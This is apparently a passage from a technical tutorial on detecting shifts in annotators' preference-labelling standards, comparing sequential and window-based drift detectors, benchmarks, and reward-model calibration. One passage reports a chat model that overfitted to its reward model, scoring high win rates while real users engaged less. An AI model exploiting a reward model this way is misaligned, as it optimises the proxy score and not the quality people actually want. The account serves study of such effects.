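Shin and colleagues' e-detectors treat the search for a change as a series of bets. Imagine a bet that multiplies the stake by 1.2 if the next label is a contradiction and by 0.914 if it is an agreement. At a 30% rate the bet is fair, because 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.70 × 0.914 = 1. At 36%, it pays about 1.7% per label on average. A gambler adds one new pound before every label and leaves all the money in play. If L is the multiplier for the latest label, the total M becomes

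M = L × (previous M + 1)

After n labels the gambler has put in n pounds, so without a change the expected total is n. A total far above that is evidence that the odds have changed. This is a version of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a 1960s method similar to CUSUM, except that it adds up the evidence for every possible starting point of the change instead of keeping only the strongest.

An e-detector is any non-negative quantity M whose expected value, whenever the developer decides to stop, is at most the expected number of labels up to that point, as long as nothing has changed. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 35,000, then M is at least 35,000 at the alarm, so the expected number of labels before a false alarm must also be at least 35,000. The developer can therefore set the threshold directly, without simulation or approximation.

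In the running example, the guarantee adds little delay. By the Brownian approximation, the Shiryaev-Roberts version with a threshold of 35,000 has a delay of about 600 labels, compared with 550 for the CUSUM tuned to the same false alarm rate. A CUSUM-style e-detector with the same threshold would take about 1,100 labels, because that threshold is much stricter than necessary for CUSUM. For this reason, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts version when a developer can't calculate a tighter threshold.

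The labels also don't have to be independent. In this example, the guarantee holds as long as the chance of a contradiction, given all the earlier labels, never exceeds 30% before the change. The developer doesn't have to know the size of the change either. They can average several e-detectors tuned to different contradiction rates, such as 33%, 36% and 45%, and the average is also an e-detector.

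A detector can have a long average time between false alarms and still often raise one early. One that raised a false alarm at the first label half the time, and otherwise waited for 70,000 labels, would average about 35,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors avoid this problem. With a threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t labels is at most t/b, so with b at 35,000 it is at most 2.9% in the first 1,000 labels. Conversely, any alarm rule that satisfies a slightly more general version of this bound, in which the monitoring period can depend on the data, is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold.

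*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves the same bound for a new family of detectors that don't assume a particular shape for the data. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) builds on the bound by adding limits on early false alarms to the usual requirement on the average time before a false alarm.

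### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale doesn't need the 30% baseline that the e-detector above needs, because it tests only whether the order of the labels matters. If nothing has changed, the labels should be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) test this in three steps. They give each observation a score, such as the difference between the actual and predicted values. They then convert the score to a p-value by ranking it among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random. If the observations are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Finally, they bet against that even spread, starting with a capital of 1.

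As long as the observations stay exchangeable, the bets are fair and the capital is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. A detector that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

In the running example, once the detector has seen many stable labels, a contradiction gets a random p-value between 0.70 and 1, and an agreement gets one between 0 and 0.70. One of Vovk and colleagues' bets multiplies the capital by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is the size of the bet. With ε = 1, the expected capital grows by 3% per label just after the change, but the typical capital shrinks by about 1.6%, because rare large gains account for the growth in the average. A smaller bet of ε = 0.35 typically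 gains about 0.5% per label. Even a valid test can therefore miss a small change if its bets are too large. Researchers are still looking for better bets, and *Betting on Moments* (2026) proposes a new scheme. It also explains that the test deliberately reduces the data to p-values because, under exchangeability, any martingale that uses the full data stays constant and can't detect anything.

Capital also tends to shrink during a long stable period, and the loss must be recovered before an alarm is possible. To avoid this, Vovk and colleagues compare the current capital with its earlier values, using conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts. These guarantee an average of at least c observations before a false alarm, instead of a small chance of ever having one. In a test that switched from white wines to red after 1,000 calibration examples, the median delay was 51 to 55 wines for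 the best of the scores based on prediction errors. It was 27 to 29 for a score based only on how unusual each wine's chemistry was, without the quality labels. An alarm from that score shows covariate drift, which a developer looking for a change of standard would have to rule out.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that standard martingales can be very slow to detect a change. When the developer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the delay can grow in proportion to the length of the stable period before the change. The paper's method restarts the bets at every possible change point and mixes many kinds of bet. In one simulation, it was up to about 350 times faster than a standard martingale.

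For a guaranteed average of γ labels before a false alarm, they prove that their delay approaches log γ divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence each new label carries on average. No detector can do better in the limit. Here the divergence is

0.36 × log(0.36/0.30) + 0.64 × log(0.64/0.70) ≈ 0.0083

With γ at 35,000, the formula gives about 1,260 labels. This is only the leading term, for changes that come after a long stable period. CUSUM's figure of 550 shows how much the smaller terms can matter at realistic sizes.

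### What these detectors assume

The standard calculations for CUSUM, DDM and EWMA assume that labels are independent. Labels from one annotator or one work shift often resemble each other, which makes false alarms more common than calculated. E-detectors allow for some dependence, and conformal tests allow for any dependence that leaves the labels exchangeable, but neither allows for runs of contradictions caused by a bad work shift.

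CUSUM also needs an accurate baseline rate. An estimate from 2,000 labels has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the true rate is 31% and the developer uses 30%, the average time between false alarms at a threshold of 20 drops from 35,000 labels to about 10,000. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points takes more than 50,000 stable labels. A developer with few labels may do better with a conformal test, which needs no baseline rate but still needs enough stable labels for comparison.

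The reward model that makes the predictions must stay fixed. If the developer keeps updating it, the rate of contradictions can change even if annotators still judge in the same way. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines the same problem for conformal tests, whose exchangeability assumption can fail when the model under observation produces its own scores.

Most of these methods look for a change in an average, and usually only for a rise. But a fall can be as good a sign of a new standard, because the frozen reward model's predictions are only a reference point here. If the annotators' new standard matches the model better, contradictions might fall from 30% to 24%, and a CUSUM for rises would stay near zero. A second CUSUM that adds up agreements would detect the fall about as quickly, but running both would produce roughly twice as many false alarms. Iovine and colleagues treat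 drift detection as one-sided because only a worse prediction calls for action, which makes sense for a classifier in use but not for a reference point.

Changes that don't affect the overall rate of contradictions are harder to find. In preference data, such changes may be neither rare nor harmless, although Ross and colleagues set them aside as very rare and harmless to a classifier's accuracy. If annotators come to value warmth more, fewer contradictions on some pairs can offset extra ones on others, as in the earlier example of pooled Chatbot Arena votes, leaving neither CUSUM a change to detect. Conformal tests can have similar blind spots. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even a drastic change can leave the p-values evenly spread when the score comes from the best possible predictor of the old data.

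## Detectors that compare an old window with a new one

A window-based detector keeps two sets of labels, an older reference window and a recent window, and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. CUSUM and similar methods track one running number, mostly to detect a rise in an average. With two windows, a developer can also compare whole distributions, such as the spread of margins or the wording of responses. But the choice of what goes into each window largely determines which changes the detector can find.

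### What the old window contains

*Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter that accompanies MOA, a program for analysing data streams, describes a common design in which the reference window stays fixed while the recent window moves forward one item at a time. After an alarm, the recent window becomes the new reference. Hinder and colleagues list two alternatives, a growing reference that includes more of the stream over time and a sliding reference that keeps a constant length and follows the recent window.

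A sliding reference can miss slow drift. Take the frozen reward model from the previous section, which new labels contradict 30% of the time. Suppose the rate now climbs evenly to 36% over 20,000 labels instead of jumping there, and the recent window holds 1,000 labels. At the end of the climb, the recent window averages 35.9%. The result of the comparison depends on the reference:

| Reference window | Its contradiction rate | Difference from recent window | Difference in standard errors |
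|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1,000 labels from before the climb | 30.0% | 5.9 points | 2.8 |
| Growing: those labels and all later ones up to the recent window | 32.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 |
| Sliding: the 1,000 labels just before the recent window | 35.6% | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

The sliding reference moves along with the standard, so it stays only 0.3 points behind the recent window throughout the climb. Chance alone typically separates two windows of this size by about two points. Lengthening each window to 5,000 labels raises the difference to 1.5 points, or 1.6 standard errors, which is still weak evidence.

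A fixed reference avoids this problem, but its own sampling error enters every later comparison. Meta's first weekly batch for *Llama 2* had 5,561 comparisons, so a contradiction rate of 30% measured on that batch would have a standard error of 0.6 points. The standard error of the difference from any later batch could not be smaller than that, however large the later batch was. A fixed reference also makes differences harder to interpret, because the prompts and responses will have changed more since the first week than since last week.

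Preference labels are few enough to keep, unlike the items in data streams, which programs often discard because they have little memory. A developer can therefore compare each new batch of labels with both the first batch and the previous one. A difference from only the first batch suggests a slow change, while a difference from both suggests a recent jump. However, each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm, and tests on overlapping windows reuse much of the same data.

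### Testing choices

For a record of zeros and ones, such as whether each label contradicts the frozen reward model, the usual test is the test of equal proportions. If the two windows hold n₀ and n₁ labels and have contradiction rates p₀ and p₁, the test statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁))

where p is the rate in both windows combined. Suppose the old window has 300 contradictions in 1,000 labels and the recent one has 360. Then p is 0.33, the standard error is 0.021 and z is 2.85. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.4% of the time.

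The STEPD detector applies this test to a stream of prediction errors. The test's approximation is poor when the counts are small, so a variant called FPDD switches to Fisher's exact test if either window has fewer than five errors or fewer than five correct predictions. Fisher's test calculates how often randomly reshuffling the same labels between the windows would produce a split at least as uneven.

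Small counts are common when a developer looks at one kind of pair, such as those where the more cautious response is less accurate. Suppose each window contains 20 of these pairs, with two contradictions in the old window and eight in the new one. The test of equal proportions, without a correction for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.028, and Fisher's test gives 0.065. According to Khan and Sadaoui, FPDD issues a warning at 0.05 and declares drift at 0.003, so only the first test would produce a warning here.

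The default windows in this family of detectors are far too short for preference labels. WSTD, a relative of STEPD that uses a rank-based test, has a recent window of 30 predictions. The change in the running example raises the expected number of contradictions in 30 labels from 9 to 10.8. At FPDD's drift level of 0.003, each window needs about 1,100 labels for a 50% chance of detecting the change.

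### Testing margins

Counting contradictions does not account for how confident the frozen reward model was. A developer can instead record, for each label, the model's margin in favour of the response the annotator chose. The margin is negative when the label contradicts the model, and strongly negative when the model was confident in the other response.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of such numbers. It plots a curve for each window showing the share of margins below each value, then measures the largest vertical gap between the curves. The height of each curve at zero is the contradiction rate, so a six-point rise in contradictions produces a gap of at least six points. The test can also detect changes that don't affect this rate. For example, if annotators start contradicting the model on pairs where it was confident and stop contradicting it on an equal number of close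 pairs, contradictions stay at 30% but more margins become strongly negative.

Raab, Heusinger and Schleif (2020), in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams*, built this test into a detector called KSWIN. It takes the newest r items in a sliding window and an equally large random sample of the older ones, and it raises an alarm if the gap between their curves exceeds

√(−ln α / r)

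where α is the significance level. (The textbook formula has α/2 in place of α, so in large samples this test gives about twice as many false alarms as α suggests.) Raab and colleagues use r = 30 and lower α to 0.0001 to allow for repeated testing. With these settings the gap has to exceed 55 percentage points. The threshold falls to six points only with about 2,600 labels in each sample.

Raab and colleagues chose a small r because they expected large windows to make the test too sensitive and produce many false positives. A larger window lets the test detect differences too small to matter for the classifier they wanted to update, but it does not make a single valid test raise more false alarms when nothing has changed. In preference data, a change of six points may well matter, so there is less reason to keep the windows short.

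The choice of input matters more than the window size. KSWIN was designed to monitor P(x), on the assumption that real drift always comes with a change in the inputs. That assumption fails when the labeling standard changes silently. Monitoring the margin of the chosen response avoids the problem because the margin depends on the label. Khan and Sadaoui describe a version of KSWIN that runs on the stream of errors. Each error value is zero or one, so the gap between the two windows' distribution curves equals the difference in their error rates, and the test becomes a less sensitive version of the test of equal proportions.

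### Testing text

Prompts and responses have too many features to test one at a time. Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features are related, such as long responses becoming more cautious while average length and average caution stay the same. One alternative is to train a classifier to tell old items from new ones. If it beats chance on items it has not seen, the two windows must differ.

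The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3), introduced in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier* (Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues, 2019), marks each item in the window as old or new, trains a logistic regression to tell them apart, and calculates its AUC. This is the chance that the classifier gives a random new item a higher "new" score than a random old item. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot separate the two groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. D3 signals drift at 0.70 or above. By default, it compares 100 old items with 10 new ones.

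These defaults are unsafe for text. A logistic regression with several hundred features can separate any 110 texts perfectly, even if the old and new labels are random. Hinder and colleagues recommend cross-validation, which trains the classifier on some items and tests it on the rest. A developer would also need much larger windows.

Gözüaçık and colleagues state that D3 cannot detect a change in P(y|x) alone, and that it raises unnecessary alarms when only P(x) changes. On preference data, D3 therefore detects only covariate drift. This is still useful, because a developer who sees choices change needs to know whether the responses changed too.

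Giving the classifier the label as an extra feature does not fully solve this. In an earlier example, annotators came to choose the longer response less often on coding questions and more often on casual ones, and the overall rate stayed the same. A logistic regression that receives the type of question and the choice as two separate features misses the change, because neither feature has changed on average. Detecting it requires either a third feature that combines the two or a more flexible classifier that can learn the combination.

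### ADWIN

All the detectors described so far need someone to choose the window lengths. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007), adjusts the length to the data so users don't have to guess how fast the data will change.

ADWIN keeps one window W and adds each new label to it. It then checks every split of W into an older part with n₀ labels and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a bound ε at any split, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops labels from the old end until no split exceeds its bound. While nothing changes, the window grows and the detector becomes more sensitive. After a change, the window shrinks to roughly the labels that followed it, which gives the developer an estimate of when the change happened.

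The bound for each split is

ε = √(ln(4|W|/δ) / (2m)), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here |W| is the number of labels in the window and δ is the upper limit on the chance of a false alarm at each step. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. The factor |W| inside the logarithm accounts for the many splits that ADWIN tests.

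Suppose the window holds 5,000 labels from before the running example's change and 5,000 from after it, and δ is 0.002. Then m is 2,500 and

ε = √(ln(20,000,000) / 5,000) = √(16.81 / 5,000) ≈ 0.058

The expected difference of 0.06 is just above ADWIN's bound, so at the true split the observed difference exceeds the bound only about 59% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution on this range, including the most variable one, so the bound is often wider than necessary. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore also give a version that uses σ², the variance of the labels in the window:

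ε = √((2/m) σ² ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′)

With δ′ = δ/|W|, the same correction as before, this version is hardly tighter for preference labels. At a contradiction rate of 33%, σ² is 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25, and the bound is again about 0.058. At a rate of 5%, the bound would be half that. A milder correction, δ′ = δ/ln|W|, helps more in this example, lowering the bound from about 0.058 to 0.043. Bifet and Gavaldà argue that this correction is enough in practice, partly because their efficient implementation tests only a small number of splits.

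| Labels on each side of the change | Hoeffding bound | Variance-based bound with the milder correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.3 points | 10.1 points |
| 2,500 | 8.0 points | 6.1 points |
| 5,000 | 5.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 20,000 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |

The shorter side of the split limits how tight the bound can get, because m is always smaller than both n₀ and n₁. If the standard changes after only 2,000 stable labels, the Hoeffding bound never falls below about seven points, however many labels follow, so ADWIN may never detect the six-point change. The variance-based version needs about 3,900 labels to detect it. After the same stable period, DDM needed about 1,200 labels, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 20 and a known baseline needed 550. After 20,000 stable labels, the Hoeffding version of ADWIN needs about 2,800 labels and the variance-based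 version about 1,400.

ADWIN is slow to detect changes but raises few false alarms, which MOA's chapter notes is typical of tests based on Hoeffding's bound. The formal guarantee allows more false alarms, because δ applies to each step. With δ = 0.002 and a test after every label, it would permit one about every 500 labels. They are much rarer than that only because the Hoeffding bound is loose, so the tighter version of ADWIN gives up some of this protection. Like CUSUM, both versions assume independent labels.

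ADWIN uses the size of the difference between the windows and ignores its direction, so it detects falls without the second detector that CUSUM needs.

### Window length and gradual drift

In a detector with fixed windows, a short window reacts quickly to a large jump but cannot detect a small change. Lengthening the window makes small changes detectable, but dilutes a sudden change with labels from before it. The table shows this tradeoff for a fixed reference window and a recent window of the same length, with a baseline contradiction rate of 30%. Each figure is the number of labels needed after the change starts for the expected difference to reach three standard errors.

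| Length of each window | Jump to 45% | Jump to 36% | Even climb to 36% over 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | never | never |
| 1,200 | 450 | 1,120 | 19,300 |
| 5,000 | 920 | 2,290 | 11,700 |

The shortest window detects the jump to 45% five times as fast as the longest, but the longest is by far the fastest at detecting the slow climb, because it can detect a difference of less than three points. A developer who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can run windows of two or three lengths at the same time and raise each threshold to allow for the extra tests.

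Gradual drift is hard to detect at any of these window lengths because the recent window mixes labels from the old and new standards. If half of its labels still follow the old standard, a six-point change appears as a three-point difference, which takes roughly four times as many labels to detect. With a sliding or growing reference, some of the new standard's labels also enter the old window and shrink the difference further.

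Comparing two windows can miss recurring drift entirely. Suppose a vendor has two teams with different standards that work in alternate weeks, and the developer compares the latest two weeks with the two before them. Each window contains one week from each team, so their averages match even though the standard changes every Monday. Raab and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in KSWIN, whose random sample of older data can happen to match the newest data. Hinder and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that changes seldom average out like this in practice. But regular work schedules make such a match more likely than it would be with arbitrary windows.

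Some methods don't rely on a single split. ShapeDD, which Hinder and colleagues describe, moves two adjacent windows along the stream and plots the difference between them. A sudden change produces a characteristic shape in the plot. This shape depends only on the length of the windows, and its position shows when the change happened. The plot loses this shape if drift is gradual or two changes come close together. DAWIDD tests whether the data depends on time, without using any split. It can handle gradual and recurring drift but usually needs more data to reach the same certainty.

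### What the benchmarks measured

The 2026 benchmark by Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 datasets. Six of the detectors were ADWIN, CUSUM, DDM, EWMA, Page-Hinkley and RDDM. All of them used their default settings and monitored the errors of a simple program that assigns each example the most common class among similar recent examples. The researchers ran this program in nine configurations so that the results would not depend on a single one.

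A detector's score combined the share of drifts it found, the share of its alarms that were false, and its delay. Datasets with gradual drift were mostly harder than those with sudden drift. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest to react, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly.

Before the main benchmark, Iovine and colleagues showed how much the ranking of detectors depends on the learner, the program whose errors the detector monitors. They ran three detectors on one stream with gradual drift, using three learners. These were naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier; a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrives; and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, which also replaces outdated branches. The score is the average number of examples between false alarms, divided by the average detection delay and multiplied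 by the share of drifts detected.

| Learner | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM had the best score with naive Bayes, where it raised one false alarm in about 238,000 examples, and by far the worst with the Hoeffding tree, where it raised one in about 1,400. ADWIN never had the best score, although it missed no more drifts than the other two with any learner. Its average delay was between 405 and 603 examples, compared with 841 to 2,858 for CUSUM. The score depends so heavily on the time between false alarms that a slow detector can beat a fast one. A developer who monitors preference labels should expect results to depend similarly on the frozen reward model, and could repeat the comparison with two different reward models before trusting one detector.

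Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods by retraining a classifier after each alarm and measuring its AUC. Their comparison is less informative about detection because they did not count missed drifts or false alarms. With a Hoeffding tree as the classifier, six window-based detectors, including KSWIN, ADWIN, FPDD and D3, had average AUCs of 0.60 or 0.61 on streams with sudden drift and 0.59 or 0.60 on those with gradual drift.

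This near-tie doesn't show that the detectors work equally well, because on several of the streams the classifier's AUC was close to 0.5, meaning it was nearly guessing whichever detector it used. One method that combines many decision trees and continually replaces the weak ones averaged an AUC of 0.94 on the same sudden-drift streams. Continual updating may work well for keeping a classifier accurate, but by itself it doesn't show a developer that annotators have changed their standard.

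The evaluation of D3 by Gözüaçık and colleagues has the same limitation, because they ranked detectors by the accuracy of a retrained classifier. D3 had the best average rank across eight datasets, ahead of ADWIN, DDM and EDDM. But they had chosen D3's settings after trying many combinations on those datasets, while the other detectors ran with their defaults. Even with this advantage, D3's lead over ADWIN was not statistically significant.

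*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) divided each stream into batches and checked which ones the detectors flagged. On three synthetic datasets with sudden drift, ADWIN flagged the correct batch every time and raised no false alarms. When the transition took 10,000 or 20,000 examples, detectors that monitor errors had false alarm rates as high as 1.0, at which a detector flags every batch from before the drift. Detectors that compare the inputs were less accurate overall, but their false alarm rate barely changed with the length of the transition.

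These false alarm rates are coarse because each synthetic stream had only two batches without drift. A detector that raised a false alarm once in 50 batches would usually have shown none. This may partly explain why ADWIN looked almost flawless in 2022 but prone to false alarms in 2026.

Results on the real datasets were mixed. In a record of Australian electricity prices, ADWIN found the correct week for a change in market rules whose date was known. On a dataset of flight delays that changed at the weekend, most detectors flagged every batch. ADWIN's best result there was one false alarm in two clean batches. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues concluded that the detectors were not fully reliable as alarm systems.

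### How the test streams differ from preference labels

Most of the synthetic streams come from a handful of generators. Each example has a few numerical or categorical features, and a fixed rule, such as a threshold or a sine curve, determines its class. To create drift, researchers replace one rule with another at a known point. Khan and Sadaoui's six synthetic streams each have 40,000 examples, three drifts, two equally common classes and no noise.

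A detector's delay on a synthetic stream is a poor guide to its delay on preference labels. Preference labels are noisy even when nothing has changed, and a new standard usually reverses only some of the choices, so the change can take much longer to detect. After 20,000 stable examples, ADWIN with the Hoeffding bound needs about 11 more to detect a rule reversal that raises a good classifier's error rate from 5% to 95%, but about 2,800 to detect a rise from 30% to 36%.

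Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that adding noise to 10% or 20% of the data made little difference to the detectors. But the noise was the same before and after the drift, so they could not test what happens when the noise level changes, as it would if annotators became more tired or new ones joined.

For a large preference collection, the gradual drift in these streams is also closer to a sudden change. Khan and Sadaoui's transitions take 1,000 examples, which annotators would label in about 40 minutes at the pace of Meta's last weekly batch for *Llama 2*. The slowest transition in the 2022 study takes 20,000 examples, or less than 14 hours at that pace. The harsher voting on Chatbot Arena developed over many months, and none of the benchmarks includes a drift that lasts half a year.

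A developer can run a more relevant test on their own data by taking a period of labels they believe to be stable, keeping the original order, and reversing some choices after a chosen date. Reversing 8.6% of the labels that agree with the frozen reward model raises the contradiction rate from 30% to 36%. Increasing that share slowly from zero imitates gradual drift. The developer can then run each detector on the unaltered labels to measure how often it raises a false alarm under the real pattern of annotators and work shifts, and on the altered labels to measure how long it takes to detect the change.

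## What to watch in a stream of preference comparisons

A detector can only find a change that affects the numbers it monitors. Most of the examples so far used one number per label, recording whether the annotator disagreed with a frozen reward model. That number is convenient, but disagreements also become more common when the responses improve, so a developer needs to know what else to record.

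### Why the prompts and responses are not enough

Monitoring only the text can miss a change in how people judge it. Before anyone has judged the responses, a developer can chart their average length, the share that refuse, or the scores a reward model gives them, but these measures depend on x alone. If P(x) stays the same, so does the distribution of anything calculated from x, however much P(y|x) changes.

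Suppose that between March and September annotators switch from preferring the longer response to preferring the shorter one, while responses still average 400 words. A chart of average response length wouldn't show the switch. The average length of the chosen responses falls, but the developer needs the labels to calculate it. A chart of a frozen reward model's margins wouldn't show the switch either, because the model gives a pair the same margin whichever response the annotator chose.

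*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated this with 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict which borrowers would default. Four monitors then compared each later year with 2008, using the borrowers' details and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. To imitate a change in P(y|x), Solozobov reversed the recorded outcome of 3% of the loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onward, and changed nothing else. None of the four monitors moved in any year.

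As Solozobov acknowledges, the result had to be exactly zero because the monitors don't use the outcomes, so it illustrates the argument without adding evidence for it. A more practical problem appeared in the unaltered data, where all four monitors were above their alarm thresholds every year from 2012 because the borrowers and lending standards had changed so much. Prompts and responses also change constantly, so a text monitor on preference data could easily raise alarms all year and still miss a change in the standard raters apply.

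### A frozen reward model as the reference

A frozen reward model gives each new pair a margin m and predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring response with probability σ(m). A developer can compare this prediction with the labels in three ways.

The contradiction rate is the simplest measure, but it treats all contradictions alike. Log-loss, the quantity that training minimises, takes the model's confidence into account. The loss is larger by exactly the margin, m, when the annotator contradicts the model than when the annotator agrees. A contradiction at a margin of 2 therefore raises the loss by 20 times as much as one at a margin of 0.1. This makes log-loss good at detecting changes on pairs where the model was confident, but poor at detecting them on close pairs, which a small change of weights reverses first.

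The third way is to check calibration. The developer groups the labels by margin and compares each group's contradiction rate with the rate the model predicts, 1 − σ(m), which is 40% at a margin of 0.4 and about 20% at 1.4. Reward models are often somewhat overconfident or underconfident from the start, so a better baseline is each group's contradiction rate on held-out labels from the reference period.

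Any of these measures may stay the same when the standard changes. Hinder and colleagues describe the connection between a model's loss and real drift as vague and dependent on the type of model, and consider loss unsuitable for monitoring in general. In the extreme case of a pair with a margin of zero, the loss is 0.69 whichever response the annotator chooses, so even a complete reversal on such pairs would not change the average loss.

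### When better responses look like a change of standard

As a language model improves, it gives fewer weak responses, and the two responses in a pair become closer in quality. Annotators then contradict the frozen reward model more often, even if they apply the same standard. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the share of correct labels depends on both the annotators' ability and the difference between the responses. In the formula σ(d · (r(A) − r(B))), halving the difference in scores has the same effect on the choice as halving the annotator's decisiveness, d.

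Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 labels from March and 1,000 from September into close pairs and clear ones. Annotators disagree with the frozen model on 40% of close pairs and 20% of clear pairs in both months, but the share of close pairs grows from 50% to 80%.

| Band | Contradiction rate in both months | Labels in March | Labels in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pairs, margin about 0.4 | 40% | 500 | 800 |
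| Clear pairs, margin about 1.4 | 20% | 500 | 200 |
| Contradictions in all | | 300 (30%) | 360 (36%) |

The overall rate rises from 30% to 36%, the same change that the detectors in the previous two sections were meant to detect, so a CUSUM on the raw contradictions would raise an alarm just as it would for a real change of standard. Log-loss has the same problem. Even when the predicted probabilities are exactly right, it averages about 0.67 on the close pairs and 0.50 on the clear ones, so it rises from 0.59 to 0.64 between the two months.

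The remedy is to subtract the expected rate for each band instead of a single baseline. A contradiction on a close pair then counts as +0.60 and an agreement as −0.40. On a clear pair, they count as +0.80 and −0.20. The average is zero in both months, so a CUSUM of these numbers has no tendency to rise. If annotators changed their standard, the average would usually move away from zero whatever the mix of pairs. Changes in the mix can also hide a real change, as happened with the "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena.

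### Why the bands do not remove the problem completely

The contradiction rate within a band of reward-model margins can rise even when neither the annotators nor the reward model has changed. Each margin is partly error, and when the true differences between responses shrink, error is likely to make up a larger part of it. Suppose true margins have a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Among pairs to which the model gives a margin of 1.4, the true margin averages about 1.1, and annotators contradict the model about 25% of the time. If the responses become more alike and the standard deviation of the true margins falls to 0.5, the true margin in the same band averages only 0.7, and the contradiction rate rises to about a third.

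New responses may also differ in style from those the reward model was trained on. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that reverse their preference when a response is reworded in a way that keeps its meaning and would not change a person's choice. A new language model that phrases things differently could cause many such errors at once, and they would look like a change in the annotators' standard.

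Training against a reward model encourages the language model to write responses that the reward model overrates. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at Meta, with a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. When users tried version 12, their depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

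Meta concluded that the language model had overfitted to the reward model, and began to treat win rates above 65% as a warning. These figures don't show how annotators would have chosen, because engagement is not the same as preference. But if annotators had shared the users' lack of enthusiasm, they would have disagreed with a frozen reward model on many pairs where it was confident, even with no change in their standards.

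To separate these explanations, a developer could reserve a small share of comparisons for new answers from two older models. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluation platforms include models that never change, as a reference. The quality gap between the two older models stays about the same, apart from the effect of new prompts. If contradictions also rise on comparisons between them, improving responses cannot be the reason. If contradictions rise only on pairs that include the newest model, the reward model's errors are a more likely cause than the annotators.

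Chen and colleagues also suggest asking annotators to choose between the two answers and, separately, to say whether each is acceptable. The acceptability judgments would show whether annotators had become stricter about all answers, which the forced choice would miss because the change affects both answers equally.

### Finding out which criterion changed

Calibration bands can show that annotators have departed from the reward model's predictions, but not why, and they can even be misleading about the cause. In an earlier example, an annotator's weights for accuracy and warmth changed from 1 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.8. If differences in accuracy and warmth are equally large and unrelated, the new margins average 0.79 times the old ones. In the bands, annotators would look at least a fifth less decisive, when they had actually started to value warmth more than accuracy.

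To find out what changed, a developer can measure features of the responses and estimate how much each one affects the choice. The usual tool is logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing A over B = γm + β₁ · length + β₂ · hedging + β₃ · refusal + β₄ · agreement with the user

Here m is the frozen reward model's margin in favour of A, and each feature is A's value minus B's. Hedging, for example, might be 1 if a response expresses uncertainty and 0 otherwise. The developer fits the equation separately to labels from each period. If the frozen model is well calibrated and already gives each feature the right weight, γ is close to 1 and the other coefficients are close to zero in the first period. If γ later falls while the other coefficients stay the same, this suggests that annotators have become less decisive. A coefficient that moves away from zero suggests that annotators now treat that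 feature differently.

Suppose the coefficient for hedging is 0.02 in March and 0.30 in September, each with a standard error of 0.06. The difference divided by its standard error is

(0.30 − 0.02) / √(0.06² + 0.06²) ≈ 3.3

which would be a rare result if nothing had changed, at least for a single feature chosen in advance. The size of the coefficient is easy to interpret as well. If the frozen model considers two responses equal and only one of them hedges, annotators in September choose the hedged one 57% of the time.

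If the developer leaves out the frozen model's margin and includes every criterion that matters, the coefficients estimate the annotators' weights themselves. Decisiveness multiplies every coefficient, so a loss of decisiveness shrinks them all in the same proportion. A change in the ratio between coefficients suggests a new standard.

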